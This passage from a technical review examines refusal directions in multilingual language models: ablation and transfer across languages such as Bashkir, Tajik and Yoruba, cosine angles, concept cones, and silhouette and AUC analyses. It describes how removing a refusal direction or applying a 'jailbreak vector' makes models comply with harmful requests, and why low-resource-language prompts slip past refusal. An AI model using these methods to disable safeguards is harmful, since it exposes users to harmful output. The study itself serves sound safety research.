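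In terms of prompts, Qwen refused about 69 of the 572 Bashkir requests before the removal and 13 after it, so 81% of the refusals disappeared. The raw rise of ten points had made a strong effect look weak. For the Bashkir direction and Bashkir requests, the same formula gives

$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{0.121} = -1.30$$

Here the number of refusals rose from 69 to about 159.

The correction also magnifies noise. Qwen initially refused only about 46 Tajik requests, so one changed reply moves the Tajik value by 0.02, ten times as much as it would move the English value. The value of 0.57 for the Belarusian direction in Tajik comes from 26 fewer refusals.

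There is also evidence that the model fulfilled requests in Belarusian after the English direction was removed. Compliance rose from 24% to 99%, and the share of requests that drew a harmful reply rose from 16% to 91%. If removal had only garbled the model's output, compliance could have risen without such a rise in harmful replies.

### Do the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail everywhere?

In Ivanova's experiments, removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. Removing the Bashkir direction eliminated about a quarter of refusals in Belarusian. Her conclusion that directions from strongly misaligned languages "fail to reliably modulate refusal behavior on any target" is therefore stronger than her results support.

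Chance variation in the replies doesn't explain these effects. Compliance in Belarusian was 24.7% without removal, and with the Tajik direction removed, the 95% confidence interval is 68.2% to 75.5%. In English, compliance was 4.9% without removal, and the interval with removal is 29.6% to 37.2%. Outside the two languages themselves, removal clearly failed only for the Bashkir direction in English, where the interval of 4.2% to 8.1% includes the original rate.

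The claim also depends on judging the source languages by different standards. Ivanova classes Belarusian among the languages whose directions transfer broadly, and its direction does work well in English and Belarusian. But removing the Belarusian direction eliminated only 13% of refusals in Bashkir, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Removing the Tajik direction eliminated a much larger share of refusals in Belarusian. A fairer reading is that English gives a strong direction, Belarusian a slightly weaker one, Tajik a partial one and Bashkir a poor one. That agrees better with her other conclusion, that universality is a matter of degree.

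The negative values need a separate explanation, because removing a direction unrelated to refusal should leave the number of refusals roughly unchanged. Removing the Bashkir direction more than doubled refusals in Bashkir and nearly doubled them in Tajik. Removal sets every prompt's score along the direction to zero. If most Bashkir prompts had negative scores, removal would have raised them and could have pushed some prompts into refusal. The model might also have understood Bashkir less well after the removal and said that it couldn't help, which a judge could class as refusal. Reading the 159 refusals would help decide between these explanations.

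In the most informative comparison, removing the English direction eliminated 81% of Qwen's refusals of Bashkir requests, while removing the Bashkir direction eliminated none on the same requests. If Bashkir had a separate refusal mechanism, removing the Bashkir direction should have eliminated these refusals and removing the English one should not have. The few refusals that Qwen produces in Bashkir therefore mostly depend on the same direction as its English refusals, but the attempt to find that direction from Bashkir prompts failed.

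### Estimating a direction from few refusals

This failure likely occurs because Qwen answers most harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik, so the average activation for those prompts contains little related to refusal.

The filter that Wang and colleagues apply to harmful prompts guards against this. It drops any prompt where the probability that the reply starts with a typical refusal word is below one half, and they sample their 128 training prompts from the rest. Ivanova follows their procedure, but neither paper reports how many prompts pass the filter in each language.

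According to Aziz and colleagues, PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language. The rough estimates below assume that a model refuses these as often as it refuses the test prompts, and that the filter keeps about the same prompts that the model refuses.

| Model | Source language | Refusal rate (%) | Estimated survivors of 260 | Effect of removal in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
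| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 95.1 | 247 | strong |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 75.3 | 196 | strong, except in Bashkir |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 70.8 | 184 | strong |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yoruba | 43.4 | 113 | moderate |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yoruba | 26.0 | 68 | weak |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yoruba | 17.1 | 44 | weak |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 12.1 | 31 | weak |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 8.0 | 21 | partial |

None of the last five rows has the 128 prompts that the procedure requires. A model must refuse about half of the harmful prompts in a language to supply that many. This requirement is much easier to meet than the 10% compliance limit that Wang and colleagues use to flag weak safety. That would explain why Belarusian works as a source in Qwen2.5-14B and Korean in Llama-3.1-8B, although both languages fail the 10% test. It would also explain why Yoruba does better in Gemma, which refuses more Yoruba requests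 than the other models.

The estimates are crude because the filter checks only the first word of the reply. For Qwen2.5-7B in Yoruba, that word is "Mo", which means "I" and can begin an answer as easily as a refusal, so the filter may keep some prompts that the model answers. Relaxing the filter to reach 128 prompts would produce Bashkir and Tajik sets made up mostly of requests that the model answers, and the resulting directions would reflect refusal even less.

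Small samples also make the average less precise. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so an average over 21 prompts has about two and a half times the error of an average over 128. Choosing the best candidate is harder too, because PolyRefuse has only 39 harmful validation prompts per language, and Qwen would refuse perhaps three of them in Tajik and five in Bashkir.

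But sample size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen refuses less in Tajik than in Bashkir, so Tajik should have fewer usable prompts, yet the Tajik direction works better than the Bashkir one in both English and Belarusian. Translation quality may contribute, since Ivanova had least confidence in the Bashkir prompts. The prompts that Qwen refuses in Bashkir may also be unusual, for example because they contain Russian loanwords that the model recognises. Or the relevant signal may lie at a different depth, since the Bashkir differences of means most resemble the English direction in layers later than the one it came from.

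A simple control would test the sample-size explanation. A researcher could compute an English direction from 21 randomly chosen prompts, repeat this many times, and see how often removing the direction still stops the model from refusing. If it nearly always did, the problem with Tajik would be how the model represents Tajik prompts. If it often failed, the weak results for Tajik and Bashkir might be poor evidence about either language. Ivanova doesn't report such a control.

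### What "universal" can mean

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper limits its claim to safety-aligned languages, and the removal experiments show why that limit is needed. "Universal" can refer to the languages in which a direction works or to the languages from which a researcher can obtain it, and the evidence for these two kinds of universality is quite different.

In every language tested, including low-resource ones, removing the English direction eliminated a large share of the refusals the model had produced. The corrected value is about 0.70 for Gemma in Yoruba, and in Qwen2.5-14B it is 0.81 for Bashkir and 0.89 for Tajik. In this sense, the direction is close to universal in the models studied.

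The evidence that any language can supply the direction comes only from languages in which the model refuses fairly often. This method can't test the claim for other languages, because it needs refusals to find the direction. A better way of estimating directions from Tajik prompts might or might not find the same direction that English prompts do.

A model may also share its representation of harm across languages without sharing everything that leads to refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model in English and several Indic languages, found a shared harm direction that was nearly perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies refusal. Anyone claiming that "the direction" is universal therefore has to specify which direction, and show that removing it changes what the model does.

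Ivanova tested only one model, and she notes that the asymmetry between source languages may be specific to Qwen. Gemma-2-9B would be a good model to check, since it refuses much more often than Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in most low-resource languages and could yield more usable prompts. Ivanova computed her confidence intervals by resampling the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of replies. The intervals therefore show how much the compliance rates might vary with other test requests, but not how much a direction would change if she computed it from other training prompts. For Bashkir and Tajik, the variation due to training prompts could well be larger.

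Removing the direction can only test refusals that happen, and repeating the experiment on more models would not change that. In Tajik, the English direction accounts for about 41 of Qwen2.5-14B's 46 refusals. The model answered the other 526 requests with the direction in place. Those are the requests that matter for safety, but removing the direction can't show whether the model represented them as harmful or how close it came to refusing them.

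## How closely the directions from different languages align

Researchers can also compare refusal directions without changing the model, by measuring the angles between them. They compute a difference-of-means vector from prompts in each language and check how closely the vectors align. If the Thai and English vectors are parallel, that explains why removing either one stops refusals in both languages. Researchers can measure angles even in languages where the model seldom refuses and removal has few refusals to stop, although the vectors are less reliable there.

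The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose the English difference of means is (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and the Thai one is (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the angle between them is about 16 degrees. A Thai vector of (6, 8) would give a cosine of 1, because length doesn't affect the cosine, and (4, −3) would give 0.

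Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, whereas two random arrows on a sheet of paper often have a high cosine. A cosine of 0.3 in 4,096 dimensions is therefore far above chance, even though the directions are about 73 degrees apart and far from parallel.

The cosine also gives a rough prediction of how well removal transfers. If an activation points exactly along the English direction, removing a direction whose cosine with the English one is $c$ leaves $1 - c^2$ of the activation's English score. That is 19% at a cosine of 0.9, 51% at 0.7 and 91% at 0.3, so removal should transfer much less well as the angle widens.

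### Parallel directions in well-resourced languages

Wang and colleagues compared the refusal direction they had selected for each source language with the differences of means from other languages, at every layer and every template token after the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity was consistently high at the layer and token from which they had taken the source direction, and it peaked around layer 12. It peaked around layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B. Aziz and colleagues chose similar layers for the same models, so the two studies were probably measuring much the same signal.

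Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal directions are approximately parallel across languages. How close they are to parallel is hard to judge, because the paper shows the similarities as shades on heatmaps and not as a table of numbers. The paper also plots the activations in two dimensions, with an arrow for each language's refusal direction, and the arrows look parallel. But a footnote describes the arrows as illustrative, and vectors that look parallel in two dimensions may diverge in the thousands of other dimensions.

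The peaks also come partly from the method. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so even within English, a direction from layer 12 would resemble the vectors of distant layers less than those of nearby layers. The heatmaps show that languages share a direction at the depth where refusal is easiest to control, but they don't show that the languages are more alike there than at other depths. The choice of token also matters, because the layer-12 candidate whose removal left Llama refusing everything came from a different template token.

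Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with refusal. PolyRefuse has the same prompts in every language, so any difference in topic between its harmful and harmless prompts also appears in every language and makes the differences of means more alike. One control would be to compute a difference of means between two harmless topics in each language. If those vectors were as parallel across languages as the refusal directions, the high cosines would mostly show that the model represents meaning similarly across languages. The removal experiments show that refusal depends on something in the shared vector, but not how much of the cosine comes from it.

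### Bashkir and Tajik at other depths

Ivanova repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B and found that only the Belarusian direction was parallel to the English one. At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with it, as expected of two unrelated directions. The Tajik and Yoruba directions also differed substantially from the English one. Wang and colleagues had counted Yoruba among the languages with roughly parallel directions, though in smaller models.

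At other layers, the Bashkir vectors came closer to the English direction. Their similarity peaked at about layers 35 to 40 of the model's 48, while the Tajik peak came at about layers 20 to 25. Ivanova interprets this to mean that the model has a refusal-related signal in these languages but encodes it at a different depth. The model may need more layers to work out what a Bashkir request means, which would explain the late peak, but a delay can't also explain the results for Tajik, where the peak is early and the model refuses even less.

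The peaks could be noise, since even a random curve has a highest point. They suggest a shared signal only if the similarity there is well above zero, and Ivanova's text gives the layer depth of the peaks but not their values. The Bashkir and Tajik vectors were probably computed from few refused prompts, and random error in a vector lowers its cosine similarity with every other vector. Removing a Bashkir vector taken from layers 35 to 40 would be a better test. If English refusals then disappeared, the shift in depth would be real.

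### Why angles and effects can disagree

Ivanova describes geometry and behaviour as partly dissociated. Her Bashkir vector is perpendicular to the English one, and removing it did almost nothing to English refusals, as the angle would predict. The Tajik direction was also nearly perpendicular at layer 30, but removing it eliminated many refusals in English and Belarusian, which the angle would not predict. Measuring the angle at layer 30 may explain part of this mismatch. The selection procedure picks a layer separately for each source language, so the Tajik vector she removed may have come from a layer where it was closer to the English direction.

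Conversely, the Belarusian direction is closely aligned with the English one, but removing it eliminated few refusals in Bashkir, where removing the English direction eliminated most. This can happen if the part of a vector that matters for refusal is small. Suppose the first entry of a vector reflects the topic of the prompts and the second reflects refusal, and two languages give (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, although they push refusal in opposite directions. Real directions are unlikely to be this extreme, but a high cosine still doesn't guarantee a similar effect.

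Two vectors at a wide angle to each other can also have the same effect, because later layers may respond to both. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because of safety, missing capabilities and underspecified requests. The directions were geometrically distinct, though those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to the rest. But steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between more correct refusals and more refusals of requests the model should answer.

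### Angles between trained classifiers

*Minionese* reports much wider angles between languages than one would expect if the directions were parallel, even for languages with plenty of text. The researchers trained two linear classifiers in each of 18 languages, one for each of two categories of harm, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using activations at the last template token. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its list of weights is a direction in activation space. For each language, the two classifiers' weights span a subspace of at most two dimensions at each layer.

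To compare two subspaces, they used the first principal angle, the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other:

$$\cos\theta_1 = \max_{u \in U,\; v \in V} u^{\top} v$$

Here $u$ and $v$ have length one. The first principal angle measures only the closest match between two subspaces, so it can make them look more aligned than they are overall. For example, a floor and a wall are at right angles, but their first principal angle is zero because they meet along a line.

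Even so, the angle to the English direction was 40 to 65 degrees for Spanish, Chinese, German and French, depending on the model (cosines of 0.77 to 0.42). For the lowest tier (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), it was about 85 to 90 degrees. The angles changed little with depth, but this comparison would not reveal a shift like the one Ivanova proposes, because it pairs each layer with the English layer at the same depth.

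These results can be true at the same time as those of Wang and colleagues, because a classifier's weights and a difference of means are different things. A difference of means records how far apart the two groups are along each dimension. A classifier also takes account of how much the prompts vary within each group, and relies less on dimensions where they vary a lot. If both groups have a roughly bell-shaped spread with the same covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of how the entries vary and vary together), the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

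$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

Suppose the difference of means is (1, 1) in both English and French, so the two directions are parallel. The variances of the two entries are 9 and 1 in English, and 1 and 9 in French. Dividing each entry by its variance gives weights proportional to (1/9, 1) in English and (1, 1/9) in French. The cosine between these weight vectors is 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees.

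Noise widens the angles further. *Minionese* has 385 pairs of prompts per language, far fewer than the thousands of entries in an activation, so many different sets of weights can separate the training prompts perfectly. Two classifiers trained on different halves of the English prompts might also differ by a considerable angle, and that angle would be a fairer baseline than zero.

The prompts also differ. *Minionese* makes each harmless prompt by replacing the harmful phrases in a harmful one, so a letter inciting violence becomes a letter encouraging peace. This matching removes much of the contrast in topic that may make PolyRefuse's differences of means look parallel, which by itself would tend to widen the angles.

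For the languages with the least text, the two methods agree better. Ivanova's difference of means for Bashkir and the *Minionese* classifiers for the lowest tier are both nearly perpendicular to English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, also found that an English refusal signal survives only weakly in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili. Their English classifier separated safe from unsafe English prompts almost perfectly, so a poor English baseline doesn't explain the result, but the models' poor command of the other languages might. In one example, the model AfriqueQwen responded to a Twi question by repeating it after what looks like a Bible reference.

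### One dimension or several

Comparing one direction per language assumes that refusal has a single direction to compare. Arditi and colleagues described their direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which seems to leave no room for others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged this. They searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal, and described these regions as concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions $b_i$ at right angles to one another, provided that none has a negative weight:

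$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With two basis directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it, removed each one and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. So a model can have several perpendicular directions, each of which disables refusal when removed. This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing one direction is enough, but it shows that theirs isn't the only one. Two perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, since removing one at an early layer may change how far activations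 extend along the other at a later layer.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, and others that are specific to each kind and shape the style of the reply. A shared core would explain why the paper's 11 directions had similar effects when added, and the specific features would explain why some refusal remained after they were removed.

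*Minionese* asks how much of a cone carries over to other languages. Its authors fitted five perpendicular directions to stored activations, starting from the English refusal direction. For each direction they measured the margin, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it:

| Model | First direction, English margin | First direction, average margin in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
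| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

Outside English, the first direction keeps more than half of its English margin in Qwen and Aya, and about a quarter in Llama. The other four directions have margins near zero or negative outside English. The second direction's margin averages −0.9 in Qwen and −0.4 in Aya, where it is negative for Japanese and Korean. *Minionese* concludes that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages. Even the first direction, though, has almost no margin in the lowest tier or in Swahili.

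The fitting procedure rewarded directions that also worked outside English, which makes the failure to find a second one more informative. But it also penalised any direction with a larger English margin than the one before it, so some of the decline comes from the procedure itself. A decline would also be expected mathematically if the margin is the gap between average scores, because that gap is largest along the difference of means and zero along any direction perpendicular to it. When the first direction is close to the difference of means, later directions perpendicular to the first can have only small margins.

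A more serious limitation is that *Minionese* fits its cones to stored activations and does not intervene on the model. Wollschläger and colleagues kept directions because removing them stopped refusals, whereas a margin shows only that harmful and harmless prompts differ along a direction. The result supports a single shared direction for telling the prompts apart. It is still unknown whether the additional directions that control refusal in English also control it in German or Thai. Removing them while the model answers German and Thai prompts would settle this.

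### A diffusion model and the assistant persona

Most of these measurements come from models that write one token after another. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaDA, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. Its developers trained it mainly on English, Chinese and code. Directions from English and Chinese each cut refusals in the other language from at least 86% to at most 3%. The best English and Chinese directions also came from nearby layers and tokens, so a shared location for refusal isn't limited to models that write from left to right.

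The researchers also decoded LLaDA's intermediate activations into tokens. In the middle layers, many of these tokens were in Chinese script for both English and Chinese prompts. If this model has a pivot language, it may not be English. That would fit the universality hypothesis better than a strictly English-centric hypothesis, but the analysis is descriptive and covers only two languages.

Applying LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B had no measurable effect. Shnaidman and colleagues attribute this to the difference in architecture, but there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates for the same concept, so a direction might also fail to transfer between two ordinary chat models. The comparison does make the agreement between languages more notable, because a model learns parallel directions by processing its languages in a shared space.

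The most detailed measurements of angles across languages are of the assistant axis rather than the refusal direction. This axis runs from a model's average activation when it plays a character to its average activation when it behaves as an ordinary assistant. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed it separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, an angle of 42 degrees, and ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish.

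They also computed some axes twice to measure how much of the difference was noise. The two English axes had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and the two Swahili axes 0.886. Correcting for noise in both languages would raise the similarity between Swahili and English only from 0.38 to about 0.41, so the Swahili axis does point in a different direction from the English one. Computing the Bashkir and Tajik refusal directions twice would show whether noise explains their near-perpendicular angles.

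Directions were more similar to the English one in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl. Average similarity was 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. Similarity of vocabulary to English didn't explain the pattern once Yoo and colleagues accounted for Common Crawl share. How finely the model's tokenizer splits a language into pieces explained only part of it. Chinese was the main exception, at 0.621 despite its large share of the web. A Chinese company developed the model, so its training may have shaped a distinct persona in Chinese, but the researchers couldn't examine the training data to check.

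The angles had only a small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages, including Swahili and Chinese, with a prompt telling the model to play an amoral character, then steered it away from the assistant persona. Steering along each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. Differences in position along the axis could matter more in practice. The same researchers tested a threshold calibrated on English, below which a safety method would push activations back toward the assistant persona. The model's ordinary state was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the method would alter normal behaviour in all 30.

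## Why harmful prompts in other languages fall short of refusal

Even if two languages share a refusal direction, a harmful prompt in one of them may not extend far enough along it. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when a prompt's score along that direction passes a threshold. A harmful Yoruba prompt could miss the threshold because the model barely distinguishes harmful Yoruba prompts from harmless ones, as Wang and colleagues believe. Or the model might distinguish them well but give both kinds lower scores than their English counterparts, as Aziz and colleagues favour. *Minionese* proposes two stages of failure. In languages with a moderate amount of text, the model encodes the harm but too weakly along the refusal direction, and in those with the least text it hardly encodes the harm at all.

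### Overlap between harmful and harmless prompts

Wang and colleagues plotted each model's activations at the layer that supplied its refusal direction. Harmful and harmless prompts formed two distinct clusters in English, but the clusters were less distinct in other languages, especially in Llama-3.1-8B.

They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt $x$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the prompts in the other group:

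$$S(x) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A prompt scores near 1 if it is much closer to its own group than to the other, 0 if it is equally far from both, and below 0 if it is closer to the wrong group. A language's silhouette is the average score of its prompts. The table lists it alongside the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Language | Llama silhouette | Llama answered (%) | Qwen2.5-7B silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B answered (%) | Gemma silhouette | Gemma answered (%) |
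|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9 | 0.389 | 9.6 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5 | 0.241 | 13.5 | 0.288 | 1.4 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0 | 0.214 | 21.0 | 0.276 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9 | 0.196 | 14.9 | 0.283 | 3.1 |
| Korean | 0.253 | 29.2 | 0.223 | 23.4 | 0.287 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9 | 0.288 | 74.0 | 0.230 | 56.6 |

English has the highest silhouette in all three models, as the explanation predicts. Among the other languages, the silhouette is a poor guide to refusal. In Llama, Yoruba has a higher silhouette than German, but the model answers 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Llama's five non-English languages in the table are in almost the reverse of the expected order. Qwen2.5-7B answers 9.6% of harmful requests in both English and Russian, although their silhouettes are 0.389 and 0.240. Gemma is the only model in which Yoruba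 has the lowest silhouette.

Wang and colleagues noticed the anomaly and suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless one. This explanation could hold because the silhouette score depends on relative distances. Average distances of 6 within a group and 8 between groups give a score of 0.25, and so do distances of 3 and 4, although the second pair of groups is half as far apart. The Yoruba score could also have been raised by the filter that drops harmful prompts the model shows no sign of refusing, if the researchers applied it here.

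But if the clusters can be close together and still score well, the silhouette score doesn't measure what matters for refusal. It also stays the same if every prompt in a language moves the same distance along the refusal direction, so it can't show whether a language's prompts as a whole lie further from the threshold.

Ivanova's results in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* fit the explanation much better. In Qwen2.5-14B, the silhouette score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The share of harmful requests the model answered rises in nearly the same order. Only Tajik and Bashkir are reversed, and their confidence intervals meet at 0.061.

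Yoruba's score of 0.085 here is less than a third of its score in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so the score depends heavily on the model or on where the researcher reads the activations. Ivanova read every language at layer 30, and Bashkir and Tajik prompts might separate better at layers where their vectors are closer to the English vector.

### Harmful prompts that the model answers

In the plots by Wang and colleagues, the harmful prompts that the model answered always lay between the harmful prompts it refused and the harmless ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has difficulty classifying the prompts in between.

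The intermediate position of these prompts may also be due to Wang and colleagues reading activations on the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. An answered prompt would lie nearer the harmless group there even if the model had represented it as harmful a few tokens earlier. The intermediate position therefore suggests that the model came close to refusing, but doesn't explain why it didn't.

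An intervention by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that these prompts fall just short of refusal. They subtracted the average activation of refused harmful prompts from that of answered ones and called the result a jailbreak vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations of prompts that Gemma had answered, Gemma refused all of them in five of six languages but still answered 23.1% in Korean. Llama still answered between 0% and 21.3%, depending on the language, and Qwen between 11.8% and 25.0%.

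Adding the vector to refused prompts had a weaker effect in most cases. Qwen and Gemma then answered between 20% and 38% of them, and Llama between 21.4% in Chinese and 100% in Russian. The difference makes sense if answered prompts tend to lie just below the threshold and refused ones well above it. Some of the groups must have been very small, since Gemma answered only about eight of the 572 German test requests. The six languages didn't include Yoruba, so the idea that answered prompts lie just below the threshold applies to languages in which these models usually refuse.

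### Scores in the right order but too low

Aziz and colleagues tested whether a direction from high-resource languages still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones in other languages. They projected activations from all 23 of their languages onto the direction they had pooled from ten high-resource languages, and measured the ranking by its AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

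The AUC also ignores where the scores lie, because it depends only on their order. If harmful and harmless scores both have bell-shaped distributions with averages $m_H$ and $m_N$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_H - m_N}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the refusal threshold is 5. English harmful prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2. In another language, the averages are 4.5 and 0.5. The gap of 4 gives an AUC of $\Phi(2.83)$, or 0.998, so the ranking is nearly perfect. But the harmful average is half a standard deviation below the threshold, so the model refuses only 31% of harmful prompts in that language.

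| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | above 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Harmful prompts refused, threshold 5 | 99.9% | 31% |
| Harmless prompts refused, threshold 5 | 0.1% | almost none |
| Harmful prompts refused, threshold 2.5 | almost all | 98% |
| Harmless prompts refused, threshold 2.5 | 31% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches 98% of harmful prompts in the other language and few harmless ones. The same threshold in English would make the model refuse 31% of harmless prompts, so no single threshold suits both languages.

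The measurements partly match this example. Aziz and colleagues found an AUC above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. In all three models, the average score of harmful prompts was lower in low-resource languages. The AUC doesn't depend on the judge that counts refusals, because it uses the dataset's own labels.

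Results from a simple classifier support the same conclusion. When the researchers set its threshold using prompts in high-resource languages, it was often in the wrong place for prompts in low-resource ones, especially for Qwen and Llama. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the target language often helped, even though the direction stayed the same. Prompts in lower-resource languages also needed a larger addition along the direction before refusal peaked.

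A high AUC and a low silhouette can occur together, because the AUC measures separation along one direction and the silhouette uses distances across all of them. Suppose activations have 1,000 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts average two units higher than harmless ones in a single entry. Scoring prompts by that entry gives an AUC of 0.92. But the typical distance between two prompts is 44.72 within a group and 44.77 between groups, so the silhouette is about 0.001. Real activations vary in fewer independent ways and have higher silhouettes, but variation in other directions still lowers the silhouette. The Bashkir silhouette of 0.046 therefore doesn't show that Qwen2.5-14B lacks a usable signal of harm in Bashkir.

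A new threshold would not solve the problem where the AUC is as low as 0.85, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap as well as shift. If the scores are bell-shaped, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two averages. A threshold halfway between them would miss 23% of harmful prompts and refuse 23% of harmless ones. A threshold that caught 98% of harmful prompts would refuse 72% of harmless ones.

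The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper describes these as failures of action and not of representation, but they conclude more carefully that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. They accept that some languages may need better representations.

Another doubt is that the score is read at the final template token, so a low score might reflect the coming answer rather than cause it. This explanation fits the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts less well. In languages where a model almost never refuses, its few refusals can't account for a high AUC, so something else must distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

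### Two stages of failure

*Minionese* tests separately whether activations contain information about harm and whether they extend far enough along the refusal direction. For the first test, the researchers measured the AUC of each language's linear classifiers (probes) on held-out pairs of prompts. For the second, they computed a refusal direction from English prompts the model refused and English prompts it answered.

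In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards for languages in the first three of the paper's four resource tiers. The third tier includes Hindi and Swahili, in which some of these models answer many harmful requests. For Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, the AUC approached chance in the late layers. Silhouette scores also fell from the third tier onwards, and those for Guaraní were near or below zero at every layer of every model.

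*Minionese* concludes that in the third tier, the models usually represent the harm but don't pass the refusal threshold, while in the lowest tier, the representation of harm itself breaks down. The paper links both failures to the wide angles between the languages' probes.

An angle can weaken refusal even when the prompts are well separated. If the harmful and harmless averages are a distance $d$ apart, and the line between them makes an angle $\theta$ with the refusal direction, their scores differ by

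$$m_H - m_N = d\cos\theta$$

With $d = 4$, the gap in scores is 2 at an angle of 60 degrees but only 0.2 at 87 degrees. A probe trained in that language could still separate the groups because it can use any direction, but a score along the English refusal direction would barely separate them.

Aziz and colleagues give a different account, in which the high-resource direction itself still ranks the prompts well. In Swahili, for example, they find that this direction works, whereas *Minionese* finds that the main direction shared across languages hardly detects harm, even though a probe trained on Swahili does.

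The evidence for two separate stages is weaker than it appears from the probe results alone. The researchers labelled each combination of language and layer "upstream" if the harm signal was too weak, "downstream" if the model represented the harm but suppressed refusal, and "mixed" if both signals were weak. Most combinations were mixed, a few in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream. Because the harm signal was also weaker in most failures, these failures are hard to distinguish from weak separation. The labels may also depend on the refusal threshold, which the researchers set at 0.95 for every layer.

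The relation between the harm and refusal signals also varies by model. If a weak harm signal led to a weak refusal signal, languages with more of one should have more of the other. Across languages, the correlation was +0.53 in Qwen but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya. The negative correlations are consistent with a harm signal being present without activating the refusal direction, but not with refusal failing for lack of a harm signal. The researchers acknowledge that their causal explanation rests on correlations.

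*Minionese* also tested prompts that were in English except for the harmful phrase. Llama still answered 82% of these when the phrase was in Yoruba and 85% when it was in Zulu. The paper attributes this to a disruption in how the model identifies the language. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't understand the phrase well enough to recognise the harm, which would fit the probe results for those languages.

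### Why the studies disagree about Yoruba

The studies' results differ most clearly for Yoruba. Wang and colleagues find that Llama and Qwen2.5-7B separate harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts fairly well, and Aziz and colleagues find a ranking far above chance. *Minionese* tests the same two models but finds almost no separation in the late layers. All three studies use Google Translate, and most of their harmful prompts come from AdvBench.

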